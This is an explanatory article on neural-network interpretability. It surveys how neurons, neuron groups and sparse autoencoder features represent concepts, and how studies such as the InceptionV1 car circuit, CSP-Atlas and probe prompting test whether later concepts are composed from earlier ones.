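# How abstract concepts are built up across the layers of a neural network, traced with groups of neurons

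## Layers, neurons, and why neurons are studied in groups

A deep neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through many layers to produce an output. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers and combines them, using weights set during training, to produce new numbers. These numbers are called activations, and the units that hold them are called neurons. In an image classifier, neurons in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while neurons near the end respond to dog heads or cars. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the inner workings of networks, often interpret this progression as the network computing abstract concepts from earlier, simpler ones. A concept here is a property of inputs that some part of the network responds to, and in practice researchers define it as the set of inputs that have the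 property.

To show this for a particular concept, a researcher has to identify which neurons represent its parts. This is hard because several neurons usually represent a concept together, and most neurons help represent more than one concept.

### Neurons in an image network

Much of the early work concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. A convolutional layer receives a stack of maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the picture. The layer makes each new map by applying one filter. A filter consists of small grids of weights called kernels, one for each incoming map (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022, *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*). The layer slides each kernel across its map, sums the results position by position and adds a constant. In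 InceptionV1, a nonlinear function then sets negative values to zero.

The result is a feature map, and most work on image networks treats the whole map as one neuron. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) states this convention explicitly. Researchers name these neurons by layer and number, so 4b:409 is neuron 409 in the layer mixed4b. Because a kernel has a width and a height, the weights between two neurons also encode where the earlier pattern has to lie relative to the later one. If the kernel linking a wheel neuron to a later neuron has its positive weights along the bottom, the later neuron fires more strongly when wheels lie low in its field of view.

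*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies of single neurons, which found detectors of small oriented stripes in the first layers, then curve detectors, and, in later layers, units that respond to specific categories of objects. The paper adds that such studies leave open "whether one feature is used to compute another".

### Neurons in a language model

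Language models are transformers, and they work differently. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

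new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream as this running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had described it as a communication channel between the parts of the model. Whatever an early block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so a neuron in layer 3 can act directly on a neuron in layer 20. Tracing concepts only between neighbouring layers will miss such links.

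The neurons sit inside the MLP block. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, start from the usual formula, leaving out constant terms:

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h)

Here h is the vector that enters the block, W_K and W_V are matrices of weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Row i of the first matrix is a vector kᵢ. The block compares it with h by a dot product and applies σ, which gives the activation aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h). Column i of the second matrix is a vector vᵢ. Multiplying out gives

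MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each neuron has a fixed pattern it responds to (kᵢ), a fixed vector it adds to the residual stream (vᵢ), and an activation that sets how much of that vector it adds for the current token. Newer models multiply the activation by a second factor that also depends on the input, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of the vectors vᵢ.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 of these neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). InceptionV1 has about 10,000. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood some 3,000 of those quite well after studying the network systematically.

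### Why single neurons are poor units

One obstacle that team met was the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give the example of neuron 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars shared some hidden likeness, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. It produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links between concepts, and researchers can't inspect those links individually.

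The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads the concepts over shared neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two concepts can therefore share neurons with little interference, provided they seldom appear in the same input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, most neurons in modern transformers are polysemantic, though the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning. One unconfirmed explanation for these is that a network gives its most frequent or important features their own neurons.

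Conversely, one concept may occupy many neurons. Suppose three neurons respond to cars, but the first also responds to dogs, the second to clocks and the third to bridges. None of them identifies a car alone, but all three firing together is strong evidence of one. Cao and colleagues argue similarly that image networks process visual features through groups of neurons, because a single polysemantic neuron doesn't reliably indicate any particular feature. The argument is plausible, but they too offer it as a hypothesis.

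Shafran and colleagues decomposed the MLP activations of small open language models into sets of neurons that fire together. They found that the days of the week share a core set of neurons, and that each day also has some neurons of its own, which promote or suppress that particular day. A researcher who studied only one core neuron would link it to days of the week in general and might never learn how the model tells Monday from Tuesday.

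A neuron group is a set of neurons that a researcher treats as one unit because they fire together, do the same job or fit the same description. In a transformer, if neuron i belongs to the group with weight zᵢ, the group writes the vector z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … to the residual stream. Researchers often group neurons that fire together on the same inputs (co-activation), but co-activation does not show what causes what.

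### Sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers have replaced neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as their unit of analysis. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero ones. Each position in the long list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In its experiments on SAE features, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses SAEs with roughly 100 features active at a time.

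There is good evidence that studying groups of neurons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers of that network. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. They also revealed curve detectors that could not be seen by examining neurons one at a time, even though researchers had already studied this family of detectors closely. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, rated the interpretability of SAE features and raw neurons without knowing which was which, then repeated the exercise with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups found the SAE features easier to interpret in every layer.

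Kim and colleagues also compared circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to account for an output. In a standard vision transformer, circuits of SAE features recovered 94.1% of the network's score for the target class, while circuits of neurons recovered 61.4%, both on a normalised scale averaged over circuit sizes. However, the neurons in this comparison appear to be single entries of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with those. Concepts are more likely to line up with entries of the hidden MLP activations, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

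SAEs also have drawbacks. The decoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. A feature may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, and the SAE has to be trained before it can be used. Shafran and colleagues also object that SAE features are not directly tied to the model's own mechanisms, whereas a neuron group consists of actual parts of the model. Arora and colleagues report that raw MLP neurons can be as sparse a unit as SAE features, and researchers still use both.

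### Attribution, ablation and steering

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they can use attribution to estimate how much it contributes to another unit or to the output. They usually multiply the unit's activation by a gradient, which is the rate at which the other unit or the output changes as that activation changes. This takes little compute because one backward pass through the network can score every unit, but the estimate is approximate and can be misleading when the true relation is far from linear.

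In ablation, researchers remove a unit's contribution and record what changes. They set its activation either to zero or to its average over many inputs, and often prefer the average because the rest of the network may never receive a zero from that unit in normal use. In steering, they instead multiply the unit's activation or add to it and observe the effect. Shafran and colleagues, for instance, gave a model the opening words "I think that", amplified one feature, and checked whether the continuation shifted towards the concept they had assigned to that feature.

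### The car detector in InceptionV1

The standard example of a claim about composition comes from *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative. One of their examples was a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars and responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Rajaram and colleagues identify it as 4c:447 and restate the finding in terms of weights: the three neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights into it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies.

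Feature visualisations, and the photographs that activate each neuron most strongly, indicated what each neuron responds to. The weights showed how the neurons were connected and how the parts of the car were arranged, with windows above wheels. The result is persuasive because it matches what people already know about cars, which is also a reason for some care. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues used this case to introduce superposition.

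Hamblin and colleagues pointed out that the car neuron receives many connections besides the three in the diagram, and that nobody had measured how much of its activity would remain without the others. Even if the wheel, window and body detectors did account for the car neuron, that explanation would go back only one layer and would not explain how the wheel detector itself is built.

Later work supports the car circuit in part. Rajaram and colleagues ran an attribution method on 100 photographs of cars and recovered all four neurons. They also found further car neurons in each of the three layers they examined, which suggests that the original diagram showed a few members of larger groups. They then retrained InceptionV1 on composite pictures and, for each of several other concepts, removed the neurons with the largest weights. This hardly changed accuracy, while removing neurons chosen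 by attribution lowered it far more. The experiment did not test the car detector, but it is evidence against using the size of a weight to judge which neurons matter.

Olah raised the general worry in his talk, asking how researchers could know that they were not fooling themselves. His answer was to edit the network. When his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. *Zoom In* reports no such edit for the car detector. Its evidence consists of weights and pictures, and in ordinary photographs wheels, windows and car bodies nearly always appear together. Neurons for all three would therefore fire alongside a car neuron even if that neuron depended mainly on something else, such as the texture of polished metal. Olah and colleagues noted that the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated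 with an object" is hard to put into words. When, then, does "this group is built from those" describe more than things that occur together?

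## What it means for one concept to be built from others across layers

A network builds a later concept from earlier ones only if it computes the activity of the later concept's neurons from the activity of the earlier concepts' neurons. Much of the evidence supports only weaker claims, such as that a concept becomes readable at some layer, that one concept includes another, or that two groups in the same layer share neurons. Each of these can be true even if the network doesn't compute the later concept from the earlier ones.

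### Readable, included and shared concepts

A concept is readable at a layer if a simple calculation, usually a linear one, can recover it from the activations there. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) measured this for hierarchies such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers learned a linear map for each level of a hierarchy and used it to derive a direction for each parent concept, such as "part of Asia". To identify the parent of a place or person, they took its vector from a middle layer and picked the direction that had the largest dot product with it. They also tried to steer the model with these directions. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then assigned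 Germany a higher probability than France.

Reading worked better than steering. In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, the parent of an organism could be read correctly in 80% of cases, but steering changed the model's answer in only 12%. Maps learned in one domain, such as locations, were also tested in another, such as people. In Llama 3.1 8B, reading stayed fairly accurate across many pairs of domains, while steering worked much less often, and for some pairs almost never. So a researcher may read a concept from a direction that has little effect on what the model does next. Where steering did work, it showed that the direction affects the output, but not that the model had computed "Asia" from "Eastern Asia".

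One concept can include another without the model building one from the other. The concept of the weekend includes Saturday, because every sentence about Saturday is also about a day of the weekend. But a model could have one group of neurons for Saturday and another for the weekend, and compute both directly from the words, with no connection between the two groups.

Shared neurons are even weaker evidence that one concept is built from another. Shafran and colleagues found that the groups for Monday and Tuesday overlap, which suggests that the model processes the two days similarly. But neurons in the same MLP layer all receive the same input vector and don't feed into each other, so the overlap can't mean that one group was built from the other.

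### A definition of composition

Composition across layers means that a later group's activity is a function of the activities of certain earlier groups:

b ≈ f(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Here b is the activity of the later group, a₁ to aₖ are the activities of the earlier ones, and f is whatever calculation the layers in between perform. A researcher could fit some function to any groups that happen to fire together, so the formula has to meet two more conditions. First, b has to depend on the earlier groups themselves, so that changing a₁ while leaving the input alone changes b as f predicts. Second, f has to hold for combinations of activities that the researcher did not use to find it. A later neuron has thousands of inputs, so no real network will fit this exactly, and the useful question is how much of b the named groups account for.

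Philosophers have long discussed the requirement about new combinations. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand the same sentences, so their use of the language doesn't tell them apart. Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence. A speaker who then understands that name with the other nine predicates is combining parts. A network trained on every pairing of ten colours and ten shapes could likewise have stored 100 templates.

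However, a wrong answer on a new combination doesn't prove that the parts are missing. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, point out that a system may represent colour and shape separately and still label a blue circle red, because it gives blue a low prior probability. The definition therefore concerns the later group's activity, not the model's final answer.

### The main forms of composition

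In a conjunction, the later group fires only when all the earlier concepts it is built from are present. A car group needs both wheels and a car body, because wheels alone might belong to a bicycle. In a generalisation, any one of the earlier concepts is enough, so a weekend group fires for either Saturday or Sunday.

A diagram of weights may not show whether a neuron needs both of its inputs or only one. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, subtracts a constant, and sets a negative result to zero. If the constant is 1.5, the neuron fires only when both inputs are 1. If the constant is 0.5, the same weights make it fire when at least one input is 1.

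In a weighted sum, each part adds or removes some amount of evidence, and no single part is necessary or sufficient. For example, a group for favourable reviews might add up words of praise and subtract complaints. Researchers can distinguish these forms by comparing the later group's response to each part alone with its response to both together.

In a chained lookup, the earlier concept helps the model retrieve the later one but is not a part or an example of it. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, a model can go from the city to the state and then to the capital. If the state is Texas, the group of neurons for "Texas" supplies what later layers need to retrieve "Austin". A chain can also contain a conjunction, since the last step needs both "Texas" and the fact that the question asks for a capital.

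A model that can do two lookups separately can still fail to chain them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models two-step tasks, such as finding a book's author and then that author's birth year. They counted only examples in which the model got each step right separately. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters still failed the combined question in 20% to 100% of those examples, depending on the task. On a smaller set of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter version, and was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Newer systems may well do better.

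### Rival explanations for the same correlation

An earlier group of neurons and a later group can fire on the same inputs without the later group being built from the earlier one. This can happen when the features they depend on appear together in the input. For example, a car neuron may seem to use wheels when it actually depends on polished metal. More photographs of the same kind won't show which feature it uses, because the wheels and the metal will still appear together.

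A model may also have learned Dallas and Austin as a single association, a direct shortcut that lets it go from one to the other without using its group of neurons for Texas. That group may still be active, since a mention of Dallas makes Texas relevant in many ways.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both routes. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to produce a ranking of the vocabulary. At each layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, they recorded how high the intermediate answer ranked. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite ranked high in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never showed up, even when the model answered correctly. Most examples fell clearly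 on one side, with the score for the intermediate answer either very low or high in 82% of them. Two tasks of the same kind could also differ. For example, adding 10 before doubling a number left a different trace from adding 100.

For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input word's embedding gives a vector close to the one the model uses to output the answer. The closer the match, the weaker the trace of an intermediate step, and this accounted for about 65% of the variation in the trace between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this as evidence that the model learns some two-step relations as one direct step. A missing trace is not conclusive, because the model could represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't pick up. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method, and they report that an intervention on the intermediate answers was consistent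 with these.

The remaining alternative is that the two groups lie on parallel paths and neither affects the other. The Texas group might raise the probability of "Austin" directly, while a separate set of neurons goes from Dallas to Austin and raises it as well. Removing either would make the correct answer less likely, so a researcher who looked only at the output could mistake the two groups for a chain. This mistake is easy to make with transformers because every block adds its result to the residual stream and the output depends on the total. To rule out parallel paths, the researcher has to change the earlier group and measure the later one.

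These explanations can all be partly true. A capital group might get some of its activity from the Texas group, some directly from the word "Dallas", and some from whatever else usually goes with questions about capitals.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

Both composition and its rivals depend on what a researcher means by a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build on the usual definition of a concept as a set of inputs, and treat an SAE feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. (They call SAE features neurons.) If C is the concept and N₁, N₂ and so on are the sets for several chosen features, the inputs on which all of these features fire together form the overlap

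θ = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ …

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such a group can match a concept. In detection, θ contains all of C, ignoring exceptions with zero probability, but may also contain much else, so a feature that fires on every vehicle detects cars. In separation, θ contains all of C and nothing else from the data. Approximation compares θ and C over the whole space of possible activation vectors, including regions with no data, and allows a stated amount of error. A group that separates cars perfectly in one collection of photographs may still fire on many things that the collection doesn't include.

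They prove which concepts a group of features can separate when the SAE uses the simplest kind of encoder, in which each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. The overlap of several such regions is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A group can therefore separate a concept only if no inputs from outside the concept lie in the space between its members. If one concept forms a ring around another, no number of features will isolate the ring. If the concept lies in the middle of others, several features can isolate it together, though none could alone. On artificial data of this second kind, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.89 with seven. F1 reaches 1 only when the group includes every member of the concept and nothing else.

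#### How well descriptions fit

Researchers can use sets to check the names they give to features. Zhang and colleagues took 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and showed another language model 30 tokens (words or word pieces) on which a feature fired and 30 on which it did not. They asked the model for a rule of at most 20 words to tell them apart. In a random sample of features, the model gave a rule for 79% and found no clear pattern in the rest. They then tested each rule on new tokens and counted it as a success if it sorted them with a balanced accuracy of at least 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Only 26% of the sampled features had a rule that passed, which is about one in three of the rules.

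A rule that passes a test may still describe the wrong set of tokens. For the letter b, a rule scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The feature that best covered tokens beginning with b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAE had learned something like "the letter near the start". A researcher who labelled this feature "begins with b" and looked for the parts of that concept would be trying to explain a concept the model doesn't have.

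Inclusion between human concepts seldom carried over to the features either. Zhang and colleagues matched each concept to the smallest feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens, and made more than 58,000 comparisons between a concept and a broader one that includes it. The narrower concept's feature lay properly inside the broader one's in only 0.8% of these comparisons. Both concepts had the same feature in 39%, and neither feature contained the other in 29%. For example, every token that begins with "tw" also begins with "t", but in one SAE "tw" was matched to the feature for w rather than the one for t.

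Where one feature's set of tokens did lie inside another's, the two encoder directions were nearly at right angles. The inclusion came from which tokens the data contained and often had little to do with meaning. When the broader feature fired on more than 10% of all tokens, the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one in only 3% of pairs. When the broader feature fired on fewer than 1%, this was true of 70% of pairs. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media.

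#### Overlaps as new concepts

The overlap of two features can be a concept in its own right. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 of them, or 31%, a rule described the overlap well, with an F1 above 0.7. A language model compared each of these 37 overlaps with the two features and classified 14 as capturing their obvious common meaning, 16 as capturing part of it, and 7 as new. In one of the 14, names of ancient peoples and words for "outdated" overlapped in words such as "ancient" and "fossil". In one of the 7, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of sorting overlapped in verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. Six of the 120 overlaps had no pattern that anyone could describe, including some where the features fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

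The inputs on which two SAE features both fire are the conjunction of two sets, but this overlap exists whether or not the model uses it. The SAE computes both features in parallel from the same activation vector. To show composition, a researcher would have to find a group of neurons in a later layer that fires on the overlap and show that the group's activity depends on both features.

### Logical formulas for neurons

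An influential method for labelling neurons has the same gap between description and mechanism. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. They marked where in each image a neuron was most active and compared these regions with human labels for objects, parts and colours. Then they searched for the formula, made of labels joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the neuron's regions. They scored each match by dividing the area that the neuron and the formula share by the total area they cover. For neuron 483, the label "water" scored 0.14 and the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16.

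Formulas of up to ten labels raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to some meaningful combination, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The formulas corrected some misleading names. For example, the earlier one-label method had called one neuron a bullring detector, but it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

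Mu and Andreas found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" by matching the neuron's activity to labels that people had drawn on the images. They did not trace that activity to neurons in earlier layers, so their method doesn't test whether one group detects water while another detects blue and switches the neuron off. The neuron might respond to a greyish ripple texture, which would not require a detector for blue.

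In another of their examples, the best short formula for a neuron was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. The formula has three parts because that label was missing, and the neuron may have no such parts. Even the best formulas also leave most of the area unmatched, with an average score of about 0.1.

### Composition as separate subnetworks

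Lepori and colleagues reasoned that a network which solves a task by combining solutions to two simpler tasks should contain a subnetwork for each, and that removing one subnetwork should leave the other mostly working. A network that had only memorised templates would not be divided this way.

In one of their tasks, a network had to find the odd one out among four images. Three images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke the rule. After training, they froze the weights and learned a mask that switched off as many of them as possible while leaving a subnetwork that could judge "inside". They tested this subnetwork on examples where only "inside" gave the answer and on examples where only "touching" did. Then they removed the subnetwork from the full network and ran both tests on what remained. If the network had separate parts for the two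 relations, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" and the remainder on "touching". If it had a single template for the combination, neither should do better on one test than on the other.

The results mostly followed the pattern for separate parts, both in two image networks and in a small version of the language model BERT that judged grammatical agreement. But the division was often incomplete. A network that combined number and contact seemed to keep contact in a compact subnetwork and spread number more widely. Three of the plotted results were also not statistically different from the method's results on untrained networks. Pretraining made the division more consistent in the language model but not in the image networks.

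This is better evidence than a formula because it comes from removing parts of the network, but it doesn't show composition across layers. The masks could cover weights in many layers, so the experiment did not identify a later group that combines "inside" with "touching". Two subnetworks on parallel paths could pass the same test. Lepori and colleagues also had to decide in advance which simpler tasks to look for.

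Later studies tested whether such parts can be reused. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model with about 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and swapping the first and last symbols. They then masked the activations of individual neurons instead of weights. The circuits for swapping and for repeating a string also did well at plain copying, which both operations involve. The researchers report that joining circuits produced subnetworks that could explain tasks outside the scope of the original circuits.

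*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) built on the 2023 findings. It hypothesized that a standard transformer develops a subnetwork for handling new combinations, and searched for one by training a mask on examples of those combinations. Such a search can show that a capable subnetwork exists, but the full model may not rely on it.

*CircuitTree* (2026) joined circuits for vowels and consonants into a system that transcribes syllables. The system reached 64.8% accuracy, close to the 66.0% from running the circuits separately. The circuits evidently can work together, but the researchers joined them, and a network that learned syllables by itself might compute them differently.

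## Choosing inputs in which the candidate parts vary separately

In ordinary photographs, wheels and car bodies nearly always appear together, which limits what a researcher can learn about a later group that detects cars. Let w and c record how strongly the wheels and the car body are present in each photograph, and suppose that the group's activity b is a weighted sum of the two:

b = αw + βc

If w and c are equal in every photograph, this reduces to b = (α + β)w. The data then determine the sum α + β, but not α and β separately. A group that uses only wheels fits the data exactly as well as one that uses only bodies, so no analysis of the recorded activations can distinguish them. A researcher can distinguish them by switching off the wheel neurons and leaving the body neurons unchanged, but first needs pictures of wheels without car bodies to find out which neurons are the wheel neurons.

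### Crossing the parts

The remedy is a factorial design, in which the researcher lists the candidate parts and builds inputs for every combination. Two parts give four kinds of picture, and each form of composition would produce a different pattern of responses. In the last column of this table, wheels have a weight of 0.4 and the body a weight of 0.6.

| Picture | Group needs both | Either is enough | Group uses only the body | Weighted sum |
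|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Body alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wheels alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary photographs supply the top and bottom rows, where all four columns agree. The bottom row is still needed as a baseline, since some neurons fire weakly on almost any input.

Everything else should vary independently of the parts. If every lone wheel lies on tarmac and every lone body stands in a showroom, the researcher has separated the wheel from the body but can't separate either from its background. Researchers also have to treat a rival feature, such as polished metal, as another part to vary, which doubles the number of combinations from four to eight. Ten parts would need 1,024 combinations, so for long lists researchers have to test only a sample.

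Researchers should set aside some combinations for a final test. With ten colours and ten shapes, they might use 80 of the 100 pairings to find the groups and the function that links them, making sure that each colour and each shape occurs somewhere among the 80. If the function also predicts the later group's activity on the other 20, it applies beyond the pairings used to fit it. However, the network's training data may have included all 100 pairings, so this result does not show whether the network can handle new ones. To test that, researchers have to keep some pairings out of the training data, which they can do only if they train or fine-tune the model themselves.

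### Python keywords with and without their syntax

Computer code suits this kind of design because a program can generate it and a parser can check what it contains. The single-author preprint *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) studies a small, eight-layer transformer that OpenAI trained on Python. The model is sparse, meaning that most of its activations are exactly zero for any given input. Wilam uses "neurons" to mean the 2,048 entries of each MLP block's output, not the hidden activations inside the block.

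The study covers 106 concepts: 43 syntactic constructs, such as for loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list". Each prompt applies one construct to one built-in. Wilam generated 50 versions of each pair, for 63,800 prompts in total. The versions differ in their variable names, which come from five subject areas, and in whether the code is at the top level, inside a function or inside a class. Some also include unrelated lines. Wilam reports 1,276 pairs and calls this the full set, but 43 × 63 is 2,709, so the design can't have included every pairing.

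Wilam recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and counted a neuron as active if its activation exceeded a threshold. A neuron passed for a pair of construct and built-in if the share of the 50 versions in which it was active met a second threshold, such as 80%. The neurons for a construct were those that passed with every built-in, and the neurons for a built-in were those that passed with every construct. Some neurons remained for each of the 106 concepts at all nine settings of the two thresholds. But a neuron that fires on any Python code would also pass, so the result is weak evidence that the model has neurons devoted to each concept.

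A neuron selected for "break" may respond to the word rather than to the statement that ends a loop. For the 58 concepts with a distinctive keyword, Wilam therefore wrote checker prompts, which contain the keyword without the syntax. The keyword appears in a string, a comment, a longer name, a dictionary key or a printed message, as in `x = 42 # break`. A parser confirmed that each prompt was valid Python and did not contain the concept.

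If A is the set of neurons kept for a concept and B is the set active on its checker prompts, the neurons fall into three populations. Those in A but not B are concept-only, those in both are shared, and those in B but not A are token-only. The concept fraction is the share of A that is concept-only:

concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

With the lowest activation threshold and the 80% rule, this fraction was close to zero in layer 1 (counting from 0). In layer 5 it was 30.4% for six one-line statements, including "import", "break" and "pass", 9.0% for the other 18 constructs with keywords, such as "for" and "if", and 3.0% for built-ins. Among only the most strongly active neurons in that layer, the fractions were 62.5% (10 of 16 neurons across the six statements), 58.2% (32 of 55 across the other 18 constructs) and zero for built-ins. The two higher figures are based on very few neurons. Wilam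 also notes that the figures for built-ins are low partly because the method keeps a neuron only if it responds to "print" inside every construct, which excludes neurons specific to one use of it.

The design leaves one of the four combinations empty because no valid program contains a break statement without the word "break". The experiment therefore can't distinguish a neuron that detects the syntax from one that requires both the syntax and the word. The checker prompts may also differ from the others in other ways. The printed examples are single short lines, and a neuron that responds to longer snippets would count as concept-only. The concept-only neurons also aren't always specific to one concept. The sets for the six one-line statements resembled each other and formed a single cluster in layer 3, so some of the neurons attributed to "break" may respond to any statement that has no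 nested body.

Wilam did not ablate any neurons, so the mapping is not a causal test. Some concept-only neurons may have no effect on how the model handles the construct.

### Probe prompts

When the inputs are ordinary language, researchers can vary a concept's context with probe prompting. Birardi and Paulo (2026) applied this method to Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They start from an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to the model's output on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network similar to an SAE, except that it imitates the MLP blocks and each feature can write to several later layers. A short factual prompt typically yields 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one graph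 by hand.

A single prompt can be misleading about what a feature detects. On "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by", one feature in layer 11 is most active on "by" and might seem to detect that word. Another language model therefore writes four or five probe prompts that keep one of the concepts and change its context, such as "The founder of Oracle is Larry Ellison". In that prompt, the feature is most active on "is". Birardi and Paulo named it "Say (founder)" because it fires just before the model has to supply the answer. By contrast, a feature in layer 0 fired almost only on the word "iPhone".

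Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature may detect one word, respond to several related words, fire diffusely across a prompt, or promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, a group drawn as one node in the graph.

In the first version of Birardi and Paulo's paper, from November 2025, Birardi used 172 features from one graph to compare these groups with geometric clusters, which ignore what the features respond to. Features were most active on their group's most common word in 42.5% of cases, against 18.3% for geometric clustering. The average similarity between activation patterns within a group was 0.762, against 0.130. But the method sorts features partly by the words on which they peak, so it had a built-in advantage on the first measure. With only one graph and no significance test, the comparison gives little indication of how large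 the gain usually is.

The 2026 version replaces it with a more demanding test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features labelled with one entity, amplified those labelled with another, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. In one case, the model answered a question about Holden Caulfield with "Suzanne", the first name of Katniss Everdeen's author. Such swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs of literary characters but only 18.9% of pairs of paintings. Swaps using random features, matched in number and layer, worked for at most 7.6% of pairs in any of the four subject areas. The figures for the labelled features use the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair. The best single combination across all the literary characters worked for 66.7% of pairs.

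Some failures suggest that the probes had not separated two concepts. To turn an answer about Windows into one about Oculus, Birardi and Paulo amplified the group of neurons named after Oculus. The model produced "Rift", the company's product, instead of its founder's name. They suspect that the group represented the product. All their probes contain some version of the concept under study. They expect that near-miss probes, which change only one easily confused concept, would separate such concepts better. One example would be a prompt about Oculus as an employer that doesn't mention headsets.

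### Questions that a model can't answer by association

Questions that combine two facts have the same problem as photographs of cars. A model may answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" by first identifying John Lennon, or it may associate the song with Yoko Ono without that step. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes work that found "shortcut neurons", which link the first and last entities directly.

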